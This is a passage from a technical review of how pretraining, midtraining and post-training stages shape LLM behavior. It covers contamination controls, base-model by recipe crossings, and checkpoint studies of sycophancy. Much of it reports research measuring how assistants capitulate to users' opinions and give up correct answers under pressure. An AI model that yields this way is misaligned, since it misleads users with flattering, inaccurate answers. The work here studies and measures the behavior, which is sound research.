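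S(after, c) − S(before, c) = [S(after, c) − S(before, c*)] + [S(before, c*) − S(before, c)]

For the random reward and the baseline of 64.3%, this gives 21.4 = 6.5 + 14.9. The 14.9 points come from better settings, with no change to the weights. But the remaining 6.5 points don't isolate the effect of training, because the two models were tested under different settings, and the trained model might also score higher under c*. A commenter raised this objection on the forum version of the analysis, and Chandak and colleagues agreed that researchers should ideally re-evaluate all the models in the same way. They had not done so because, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models were not publicly available.

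Other evidence suggests that format accounts for much of the gain. When Wu and colleagues repeated the random-reward experiment, the model's score mostly rose toward the level the base model reached without a template. Qwen's instruction-tuned version, which had already learned the template, gained little. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team maintained that their results hold across several prompts, but also found that meaningless filler text in the prompt raised the base model's score by 19.4 points with no training, nearly as much as random rewards did. Adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python" raised it by 15.0 points.

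The answer-extraction program can also affect the baseline. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes a rule in Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation code for questions whose correct answer is a letter. If the program extracts something other than a letter, it searches the text for one. Without such a rule, a model could lose points for its formatting and regain them by learning the expected format in RL.

Experimenters can avoid crediting such gains to training by choosing the best prompt and decoding settings for each model on problems outside the test set, then testing both models with each model's chosen settings.

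### Different contamination, different controls

Besides test problems, contamination can include practice on a test's format, assistant transcripts in web text, and instruction data in midtraining. These can also skew the results of attribution experiments, and they require different controls.

For test items, experimenters can use new problems or check whether the model can complete old ones. But a model may have trained on a text that it can't recite. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how much of a trace such a text leaves. They repeated the midtraining of OLMo 2 1B with 7,814 documents planted in the data. They chose each document by coin flip from a pair of the same kind and of similar length and difficulty. The control was a run that Ai2 had already released, with the same seed and otherwise identical data.

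For each document, the team calculated the change in average log-probability per token from the control model to the new model. They then subtracted the partner's change from the planted document's. The partner is necessary because training on similar texts also makes a document more predictable. Scientific papers that the team had not planted gained 0.042 per token, while planting a paper once added only 0.023 beyond its partner's gain. Without partners, the team could easily have mistaken the model's familiarity with a topic for memory of the document.

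Across sources, planting a document once made each of its tokens about 2% more probable on average. Even with the control model available, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of unplanted documents caught only 3.8% of the planted ones. Detection was much easier for groups of documents, where 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of finding the effect. For scientific papers, the test began to catch most individual documents somewhere between four and eight exposures. Llama's low completion rate on MATH-500 therefore doesn't prove that its pretraining data was clean.

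Banaei and colleagues also put both models through Ai2's full post-training recipe, and 89% of the average effect remained. Comparing a base model with the assistant trained from it therefore doesn't remove this kind of contamination, because both models probably retain it. The experiment required the original data, its order and a nearly identical control model, none of which is usually available for models with private training data.

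Practice on a test's format, such as many multiple-choice questions in the pretraining data, can raise scores even if no test question has leaked. To correct for this, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tuned all the models on the same task data before comparing them. Before the correction, newer models scored higher on MMLU than older ones for the same pretraining compute. After the correction, old and new models followed the same trend, and accuracy began to rise at much smaller model sizes.

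The same correction could make RL experiments fairer. Experimenters could first tune the Qwen base model on a few correctly formatted solutions to unrelated problems, so that gains from learning the format would not be attributed to RL. This method is less suitable for studying behaviors such as sycophancy, because example answers that agree or disagree with a user would teach the behavior being studied.

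Assistant transcripts in web text are a particular problem for studies of conduct, because a base model may have learned another assistant's refusals from them. Researchers can avoid most of this text by using older base models such as LLaMA 1, or they can search for the transcripts if the corpus is open. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 TiB of OLMo 2's data for passages of at least 40 words that exactly matched their documents. A similar search would find copied transcripts but miss paraphrases. Removing the transcripts it finds and pretraining again would show whether they affect the model's conduct.

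Instruction data in midtraining is easier to find because developers include it on purpose, but not all of them publish what they used. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) attributes the Qwen2.5 base models' ability to follow instructions to the large amount of synthetic data in their pretraining. If a developer has released a checkpoint from before midtraining, experimenters can compare it with the final base model, but a difference between the two could come from anything in the midtraining mix. Repeating midtraining with ordinary text in place of the instruction data would isolate the effect of that data.

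Researchers can also add such data to a model that had little of it. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, RL barely improved Llama-3.2-3B. It helped much more after the team continued the model's pretraining on math text, with or without a further stage on math questions joined to their answers. So the same RL can have very different effects depending on the earlier training data. The added questions and answers also gave the model more math to learn from, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from their format. To measure that, the team could train another copy on the same questions and answers, with each question in a separate document from its answer.

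## Crossing base models with tuning recipes

As the Qwen results showed, the same training can affect two base models differently. A factorial design measures such differences by running every combination of two or more factors. In the simplest version, an experimenter applies two post-training recipes to each of two base models and compares the four resulting models. All four can answer questions in the same format, so the experimenter doesn't need a prompt that also works for an untuned model.

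### Reading a two-by-two table

Suppose that base models P1 and P2 each go through recipes T1 and T2, and that the experimenter counts how often each resulting model recommends the default option in a choice. These percentages are invented:

| | Recipe T1 | Recipe T2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base P1 | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Base P2 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Average | 45 | 30 | |

A factor's main effect is the difference between the average scores at its two levels. This difference is 55 − 20 = 35 points for the base model and 45 − 30 = 15 points for the recipe. The interaction, calculated as in the URIAL comparison, is (60 − 50) − (30 − 10) = −10 points.

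Released models usually supply only two of the four cells, P1 with T1 and P2 with T2. The patterns below, also invented, show why that isn't enough:

| Origin of the behavior | P1, T1 | P1, T2 | P2, T1 | P2, T2 | Base effect | Recipe effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Recipe only | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Particular pairings | 50 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

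The released models have rates of 50% and 20% whether the behavior comes only from the base model or only from the recipe. If the behavior depends on particular pairings of the two, both main effects are zero, even though changing the recipe changes each model's rate by 30 points. A factor can therefore influence the behavior even when its main effect is zero.

### Swapping the tuning data of OLMo and T5

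Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used this design to look for the origin of cognitive biases. These are systematic departures from rational judgment, such as the framing effect, in which rewording a choice changes the decision even though the facts stay the same. They used two base models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B. The released assistant based on OLMo was finetuned on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and the one based on T5 was finetuned on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks.

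The team measured 32 biases by comparing answers to paired prompts. To test anchoring, for example, they asked the model what share of a resource it would allocate, either directly (the control) or after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model shifts in the direction typical of people.

To measure noise, Itzhak and colleagues first tuned each base model on its original dataset three times with different random seeds, which change the order of the training examples and the starting values of newly added weights. Some biases varied widely between runs. T5 tuned on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for in-group bias, a preference for members of one's own group. Averaged over seeds, the 32 scores correlated at 0.49 with those of the released OLMo assistant and at 0.59 with those of the T5 one, so they account for only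 about a quarter to a third of the variation in the released models' scores.

In the second step, which it calls cross-tuning, the team tuned each base model on the other's dataset, again with three seeds. The two steps gave 12 models in a two-by-two design, and the analysis also included the two released assistants.

### How closely the bias profiles grouped

Each model's scores form a profile of 32 numbers. Itzhak and colleagues sorted the profiles by base model and then by dataset, and checked which grouping fitted better. One of their measures is the silhouette score. For a model whose average distance is a to the others in its group and b to those in the other group, it is

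s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is near 1 if the groups are compact and far apart, and near 0 if they overlap. These are the averages over all the models:

| Grouping | Silhouette | Distance within groups | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By dataset | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

The profiles grouped more closely by base model than by dataset, and the team concludes that the biases come mainly from pretraining. In an analysis with separate scores for each scenario, an algorithm that wasn't given the models' origins also sorted them by base model, with two exceptions.

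However, a silhouette of 0.104 means the groups overlap heavily. Models with different base models were only 12% farther apart than models with the same one. Judging by the published standard deviations, two runs with the same base model and dataset typically differ by about 1.1, so seed noise makes up most of the distance between any two models.

Calculated from the published scores, with the three seeds in each cell averaged, the root-mean-square effect across the 32 biases is 0.13 for the base model and 0.11 for the dataset. The interaction, halved to put it on the same scale, is 0.10. Seed noise alone would produce about 0.08 for each of the three. The base effect is larger than the dataset effect for 18 biases and smaller for 13, with one tie. The base model probably matters more, but the difference is too small to justify dismissing the tuning data.

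Individual biases show different patterns:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Negativity bias | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The framing effect depends almost entirely on the base model, while negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight, depends mostly on the tuning dataset. If most biases had depended on the dataset in this way, the experiment would have supported tuning as their origin. Even the result for negativity bias is uncertain, though, because OLMo's three runs on the same dataset, Tulu-2, scored −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10.

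Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic. Before tuning, the two base models had almost the same score, 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. After tuning on the same data, their scores moved in opposite directions. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a bias that becomes visible only after tuning. The untuned models may also have scored near zero because they couldn't do the task. The team chose this bias because the released models differed on it, so the bias shouldn't be treated as typical.

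### What the base-model effect includes

OLMo and T5 differ in more than their corpora. T5 has 11 billion parameters to OLMo's 7 billion, and an older architecture with separate parts for reading the prompt and writing the answer. It was trained mainly to fill gaps in text, whereas OLMo was trained to predict the next token. The base-model effect combines all these differences, so the experiment can't show which of them matters.

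To test the result on other models, Itzhak and colleagues analyzed six that other teams had tuned from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The profiles again grouped more strongly by base model (silhouette score 0.096) than by dataset (0.014). Because the two base models are the same size and similar in design, T5's unusual architecture is unlikely to explain the whole result. But six models is a small sample, and the developers of both base models kept their pretraining data private. Isolating the effect of the corpus would require pretraining the same architecture on different data, which the team considered too expensive.

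Each base model is also the product of a single pretraining run, and repeating the tuning doesn't average out the peculiarities of that run. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured this kind of noise in an experiment with several base models for each data recipe. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points between base models with the same recipe and 2.1 points between tuning seeds. With n_B base models and n_P tuning seeds for each, the standard error of a recipe's average is

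√((σ_B² + σ_P² / n_P) / n_B)

where σ_B and σ_P are the two standard deviations. One base model with four tuning seeds gives an error of 2.93 points, while two base models with one seed each give 2.43, from half as many tuning runs. Additional base models help more because each one averages out both kinds of noise.

### Stronger tuning and other recipes

Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. They checked that their models achieved at least 85% of the released assistants' improvement on MMLU, but a bias can need more tuning to change than a test score does. On belief bias, the fully tuned T5 assistant scored 0.50 and the three LoRA runs on Flan scored between 0.09 and 0.11, so the lighter tuning missed most of the change, at least for this bias. Neither recipe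 included preference optimization or RL.

A different crossing led to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tuned all the weights of four Llama-3 and Qwen3 base models on each of two SFT datasets, Alpaca and WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o classified the models' replies to 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion as supportive, neutral or opposed. On immigration, tuning Llama-3-3B on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral reply by 0.38. Tuning it on Alpaca raised that probability by 0.01 and the probability of a supportive reply by 0.15. The team concludes that SFT largely sets a model's stances.

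The two findings can both be right. WildChat contains replies about contested topics from a chatbot that tended to stay neutral, so it includes direct examples of the behavior. Tulu-2 and Flan probably contain few such examples of most cognitive biases. Bhatia and colleagues also studied only changes during post-training, so their results don't measure how much pretraining contributed.

The choice of recipes matters as much as the choice of base models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, compared four post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Each replied to forum threads in which another model had already commented, and a program checked the last paragraph for hedging phrases. When Meta's assistant had commented first, these were the shares of replies that hedged:

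| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Replies with hedging |
|---|---|
| Meta's assistant | 40% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 28% |
| Tülu 3 after RL | 29% |
| DeepSeek's version, tuned on R1's reasoning | 20% |

The two Tülu versions never differed by more than 2 points, whichever model had commented first, while Meta's and DeepSeek's versions differed by 6 to 20 points. An experimenter's conclusion about how much the recipe matters would therefore depend on which pair they compared. The phrase list is a crude measure, and on these replies it agreed only moderately with a language model's judgments (a kappa of 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

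The amount of tuning data can also change the size of the base-model effect. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models, which score replies during RL. The Llama versions favored words related to agency, while the Gemma versions favored words related to communion, or closeness to others. The gap narrowed with more preference data, but the source of the data made little difference. Stopping after a small amount of training would therefore have overstated the lasting influence of pretraining. In another set of reward models, trained with a method that preserves more of the base model, a clear gap remained after more than 630,000 preferences.

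Even when a base model and its tuned version prefer the same answer, the tuned model may also have learned that answer from the tuning data. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B favored particular answers on 17.8% of prompts before SFT and 35.8% after it. Biases that persisted when the prompt was reworded matched the base model's preference more often than those that did not. However, in the cases examined, a search of the SFT data found examples that could explain the tuned model's answers, even where the base model already preferred them.

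### Changing the order of stages

The order of the post-training stages can also be a factor. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger crossing, with three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B) and five paths through SFT, DPO and GRPO. It used multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. Each training set mixed the two groups' answers in a chosen proportion, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. With three pairs of groups, the design has 495 combinations.

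Every path began with SFT, and only the last stage used the chosen mixture. Earlier stages used equal shares of both groups' answers. The team then measured amplification, which is how far a model's answers exceeded the imbalance in its training set. If 70% of the training answers were Democratic and the model sided with Democrats on 90% of the questions where it matched either group, the amplification would be 20 points. These are the averages over the base models and pairs of groups, on questions that the training set covered in other words:

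| Path | Amplification |
|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 |

Running GRPO after DPO instead of before it reduced amplification from 12.9 to 4.4 points, and amplification fell in eight of the nine combinations of base model and groups. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that most of the answers sampled during GRPO are identical, which leaves the model little to learn from. DPO doesn't depend on varied samples, so it can still change the model after GRPO.

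However, reversing the order also changed which method received the unbalanced data. One way to separate these effects is to compare the two paths that end in GRPO, since both used GRPO on the unbalanced data. Adding a balanced DPO stage before GRPO lowered amplification from 8.9 to 4.4 points. Earlier training therefore affects what the model learns from GRPO, but much of the difference between the two orders may come from the method used last. Using the same data mixture at every stage would test the effect of order more cleanly.

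The effect of the path also depended on the base model. SFT followed by GRPO produced an average amplification of 11.7 points in Llama and 12.8 in OLMo-2, but only 2.1 in Qwen3.

A further experiment asked whether later training could remove a preference that SFT had already created. The team started from 11 SFT versions of each base model, with preferences ranging from strongly Republican to strongly Democratic. They used the same mixture in every stage before the last, then tried all 11 mixtures in the final stage. A second round of SFT could always restore a balance between the parties, with a final mixture between 40% and 60%. The longer paths often couldn't do so with any mixture:

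| Base model | Failures with GRPO last | Failures with DPO last |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 8 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

The better order therefore differed between Qwen3 and OLMo-2. The team repeated the amplification experiment with other seeds but did not repeat this experiment. In those repeats, OLMo-2 with DPO last varied more between seeds than any other combination, so the contrast in the bottom row needs replication.

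The scoring method accounts for some of the amplification. As with the sycophancy scores, counting only the most probable answer can exaggerate a moderate preference. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification fell for all five paths, most for SFT. They warn that the ranking of the paths can change with the scoring method.

The models had also partly learned which option numbers to choose. Reversing the order of the options usually reversed the relationship between the training mixture and the measured preference. Before SFT, the base models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions, so the team couldn't measure which preferences the models had acquired in pretraining.

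## Following sycophancy through released checkpoints

Comparing a base model with its finished assistant treats post-training as a single step. If the developer has also released the checkpoints in between, experimenters can give each one the same test and see at which stage the behavior changes. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) does this for sycophancy with 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, including 504 from pretraining.

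### The planted verdict and the neutral turn

If each model answers a question before receiving an objection, the models start with different answers and different levels of confidence in them. Huang and Cai avoid this by writing the first answer themselves, a method they call planting a verdict.

Each trial begins with a short first-person account of a moral situation, such as putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The user asks whether this was wrong or acceptable. The transcript then shows the assistant giving one of the two verdicts, and Huang and Cai run every account once with each. Next, the user states an opinion ("I'm fairly confident this was acceptable"), objects without naming a verdict ("Are you sure?"), or makes a neutral remark about having looked at the question again that evening. The model then gives a second verdict, and Huang and Cai measure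 the probabilities it assigns to the two verdict words.

The model flips if its second verdict differs from the planted one. The two main measures, each averaged over the two planted verdicts, are

- capitulation = (flip rate when the user states the opposite opinion) − (flip rate after the neutral remark)
- deference = ½ × [(probability of "wrong" when the user says "wrong") − (probability of "wrong" when the user says "acceptable")]

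In this invented example, the percentages are the probability that the second verdict is "wrong":

| Planted verdict | User says "wrong" | Neutral remark | User says "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 90% | 80% | 40% |
| Acceptable | 70% | 30% | 20% |

When the user disagrees, the model flips from "wrong" 60% of the time and from "acceptable" 70% of the time, an average of 65%. After the neutral remark, it flips 25% of the time on average, so capitulation is 0.40. Switching the user's opinion changes the probability of "wrong" by 50 points in each row, so deference is 0.25, half its maximum.

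The neutral remark is needed because models also drop planted verdicts without pressure. At the end of Olmo 3 7B's first pretraining stage, the average flip rate after the neutral remark was 0.46. Planting both verdicts keeps a preference for one word from being counted as capitulation. A model that always said "wrong" would flip half of the planted verdicts with or without pressure, so its capitulation would be zero.

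However, the model didn't choose the planted verdict, so changing it can mean correcting a mistake rather than giving up an answer the model would have reached itself.

### When yielding appears in training

In Olmo 3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 and deference from 0.21 to 0.43 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction data entered the mix. Capitulation to objections that don't state a verdict was still slightly negative at step 2,000 and reached 0.17 by step 4,000.

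The published rates imply that flips after an opposing opinion rose from about 70% to 91%, while flips after the neutral remark fell from 46% to about 32%. So roughly 0.14 of the 0.35 increase in capitulation came from the model flipping less often after the neutral remark. When the user's opinion was already in the first message and there was no planted verdict, deference stayed at 0.33 to 0.34. Midtraining therefore seems to have changed how the model handles a second turn more than how it responds to opinions in general.

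Other lineages changed at different points. In Apertus 8B, capitulation rose mostly during SFT, from 0.10 at the end of pretraining to 0.27, and was 0.30 at release. K2-Horizon 3.7B already capitulated at its first available checkpoint and showed no lasting trend over 53 checkpoints. In most lineages, capitulation was present before post-training, which then raised or lowered it by a median of 0.11.

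The timing in Olmo 3 suggests that the model learned to capitulate from instruction data, but Apertus's pretraining data also included instruction-style text, and its capitulation stayed low until SFT. Olmo 3's midtraining mix also added thinking traces and changed the rest of the corpus. Huang and Cai could observe the rise only with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, because the early checkpoints failed a comprehension check in the chat template.

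The effect of post-training also depended on the questions. The Instruct route lowered Olmo 3 7B's capitulation on the moral accounts but raised it from 0.39 to 0.50 on a second set of 240 true or false factual claims. On these claims, capitulation was 0.06 for the base Llama-3.1 8B and 0.12 to 0.25 for the three assistants tuned from it. A researcher who studied only this Llama family and only these claims could reasonably conclude that sycophancy comes mostly from post-training.

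### Which questions a model yields on

Two models may yield the same amount on average but on different questions. Huang and Cai therefore distinguish the average amount of yielding from the item map, which records the effect of pressure on each of the 240 questions. They calculate the map in log-odds because a model that already flips on nearly every trial of a question can't flip much more often.

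To find out when a released model's map forms, they try to predict it from earlier checkpoints. Two maps could look similar just because both models are unsure about the same questions, so the prediction starts from the earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure. It then adds that checkpoint's own map. Huang and Cai fit the prediction on four fifths of the questions, test it on the rest, and repeat this until they have tested every question. The measure is

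I = 1 − (squared error with the answers and the map) / (squared error with the answers alone)

If the map reduces the error from 100 to 15, I is 0.85. A value of 0 means the map leaves the error unchanged, and a negative value means the map increases it.

They compare each model's own earlier checkpoints with a sibling, a model that shares its base but went through different post-training. These are the results for capitulation to a stated opinion on the moral accounts:

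| Released model | Base model | Own SFT | Own DPO | Best sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.14 |

For Tülu 3 8B, the model's own preference-stage checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while the best sibling (another assistant built on Llama-3.1 8B), Meta's assistant, removed 19%. Siblings can differ widely. In the peanut account, an opposing opinion raised the flip probability from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes 3, also a sibling, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's assistant.

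Huang and Cai conclude that the map forms during a model's own post-training. This is useful to auditors, who often can't check every question. For Tülu 3 70B, Huang and Cai listed the fifth of the questions on which the released model yielded most. The same list made from the model's own DPO checkpoint matched 90% of it, compared with 50% for a sibling's list and 20% for a random one.

Some of the contrast comes from how closely the models are related, though. Tülu 3's DPO checkpoint is only one RL stage away from the released model, while Meta's assistant shares only the base model with it. A high score for the DPO checkpoint therefore partly means that RL changed little. The measure also leaves out whatever the base model passes on through its answers without pressure. Along the three routes that Huang and Cai analyzed in detail, these answers alone explained 30% to 45% of the variation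 in the final map at some pretraining checkpoints.

Whether the map forms in post-training also depends on the route. Ai2 trained five versions of Olmo 3 7B with RL directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. With the plain labels, the base model's maps removed 33% to 94% of the remaining error for these versions. This fits the earlier evidence that RL changes a model's token probabilities less than SFT does.

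It is less clear what the map depends on. Near the end of Olmo 3 7B's midtraining, one checkpoint's map predicted that of a checkpoint about 2,700 steps later with an I of 0.90, so measurement noise can't explain all the changes elsewhere. But the later map predicted that of the first checkpoint in the long-document stage with an I of only 0.09, even though most of that stage's data comes from the midtraining mix. The map may therefore reflect accidents of training as much as what the model learned from the data about agreement. Huang and Cai had only one run per recipe. Repeating Tülu 3's post-training with another random seed would test whether the recipe determines the map. It may not, since some of Itzhak and colleagues' bias scores varied considerably between seeds.

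### Three tests of the same stages

Yang and colleagues used fewer lineages but three different tests. They argue that preference optimization is not the main cause of sycophancy. SycEval measures how often a model drops a correct answer to a math or medical question after the user's rebuttals. The Perez test uses opinion questions with user biographies, and ELEPHANT scores replies to requests for advice. These are the sycophancy scores in percent:

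| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference stage | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
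| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the model did after preference optimization. Preference optimization raised the score in only four of them, by an average of 4.2 points.

This is good evidence that sycophancy doesn't usually begin with preference optimization in these models. But the 92% compares levels, so the SFT checkpoint's figure includes sycophancy the base model already showed. On SycEval, the base models would score 123% to 137% by the same measure. The Perez test offers two options, so a model that ignored the user would score about 50%. Tülu 3's score on that test rose 19.9 points between the base model and the end of DPO, and 7.2 of those points, over a third, came during DPO. Olmo 3's largest rise on the test, 11.7 points, came in the RL stage after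 DPO.

In the table, the direction of the change from base to SFT also depends on the test. The score fell by 8 to 18 points in all three families on SycEval, but rose by 8 to 20 on Perez and by 27 to 35 on ELEPHANT. The tests measure different behaviors, and they also handle base models differently. The ELEPHANT scores for base models cover only the replies that passed the coherence filter. SycEval tests each model on the questions it first answered correctly, so a base model's score may reflect a different and less firmly held set of answers.

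The wording of a test can change which training stage looks responsible, even when the checkpoints are the same and the behavior is similar. Yang and colleagues found that DPO raised Olmo 3's SycEval score by 3.3 points. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that DPO raised the rate at which the model gave up correct answers from 12.5% to 31.6%. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all 49 of their models had answered correctly, and 11 challenges that didn't suggest another answer, such as "That's wrong! Try again."

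When Blank and colleagues added a specific wrong answer to the challenge, the SFT checkpoint gave in 97.5% of the time and the DPO checkpoint 96.7%. The SFT rate was already so high that DPO could barely raise it, so an experimenter using only this wording would have attributed the behavior to SFT or an earlier stage. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals also proposed answers, which may be why they saw so little change. The shared question set makes Blank and colleagues' models easier to compare, but it comes from the 7% of the full test that every model got right, so the questions are probably mostly easy.

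### What else changes with a stage

Finding a change between two checkpoints doesn't identify its cause. SFT and DPO differ in their data, objective and amount of training, and a developer usually changes all of these at once. Huang and Cai acknowledge that their checkpoints show where changes occur but not which training ingredient caused them. Yang and colleagues point out that a habit that appears at SFT may also come from the preference training of the assistants that wrote the SFT data.

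Midtraining makes the boundary between pretraining and post-training harder to draw. SmolLM3 has a midtraining checkpoint between its base model and SFT, which scored 24.5% on SycEval. SFT lowered the score by 12.5 points relative to the base model but raised it by 28.9 points relative to the midtraining checkpoint. Olmo 3's rise in capitulation counts as an effect of pretraining because it happened in midtraining. If Ai2 had put the same instruction data into SFT instead, a similar rise would have counted as an effect of post-training.

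A study of another behavior in the same family shows how to rule out one alternative explanation. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 replies to each prompt from 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints on 15 tasks. They turned each reply into a vector that represents its meaning and measured how far apart the vectors were. These are the changes in diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

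| Route | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL directly from the base model | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this format might make its answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started each reply with an empty reasoning block so that the model answered directly. Its accuracy fell by 18% on school-level math and 32% on geometry, but its answers did not become more varied overall. The loss of diversity must therefore lie mostly in the weights, not the format. However, the models had not trained on empty reasoning blocks, and the team measured the variety of only the final answers, not the reasoning.

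Karouzos and colleagues link the different patterns to the SFT data, since two models wrote the replies in Think's data and a wider range of sources supplied those in Instruct's. But because Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, it raised diversity from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. The −38 in the table compares Instruct with the base model, so it has the wrong sign for the effect of Instruct's SFT. To separate the effect of the data from that of the starting point, experimenters could run Instruct's SFT directly from the base model.

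### Replacing the preference pairs

Blank and colleagues went beyond locating the change and altered the preference stage itself. About half of the pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct came from two fixed models, with Qwen3-32B writing the better reply and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B writing the worse one. The team started each run from Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint and changed the pairs or the objective. These are the rates at which the resulting models gave up correct answers when the challenge named no alternative:

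| Training after SFT | Rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on all of Ai2's pairs | 31.6% |
| SFT on the better replies alone | 21.3% |
| DPO on the Qwen3 pairs only | 38.1% |
| DPO on the Qwen3 pairs with better and worse swapped | 0.6% |

Both the training text and the training objective matter. SFT on the better replies produced less than half the increase that DPO did, though it also used a higher learning rate. Five other methods that learn from the contrast between better and worse replies gave rates of 32% to 44%. A sixth gave a similar rate, but nearly half of its second answers were unreadable.

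Tülu 3 provides the clearest test of whether DPO itself causes sycophancy. The official DPO stage lowered the sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the same SFT checkpoint and prompts but had the two Qwen3 models write new replies, DPO raised the rate to 27.0%. The direction of DPO's effect therefore depended on the replies, and a claim about that effect is incomplete unless it specifies them.

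Blank and colleagues propose that DPO passes on the difference in sycophancy between the two models that wrote the replies. Qwen3-32B gave up 13.6% of its correct answers, and Qwen3-0.6B gave up 0.6%. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of writers, the log ratio of the writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. However, the more sycophantic writer was usually also larger and more capable, so a difference in quality could produce much of the same pattern.

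Individual pairs give mixed evidence. OLMo-2 7B is more sycophantic than OLMo-2 32B, and preferring its replies led to a higher sycophancy rate (17.9%) than preferring the larger model's (11.9%), as the explanation predicts. But preferring Qwen3-14B's replies raised the rate to 24.5%, while preferring Qwen3-4B's lowered it to 6.6%, even though Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic. The writers' sycophancy rates can't explain that result. Comparing writers of similar quality but different sycophancy rates would better distinguish between the two explanations.

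The preference data did not obviously reward giving in to the user. Only 4% of the examples were multi-turn conversations, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact. A language model judged that 5.9% of the preferred replies and 6.4% of the rejected ones agreed with the user's view. Removing the 60,000 examples that an activation-based method ranked as most responsible did not reduce the sycophancy. Yet DPO on 75,000 randomly chosen Qwen3 pairs was enough to raise it to the level of the official DPO checkpoint.

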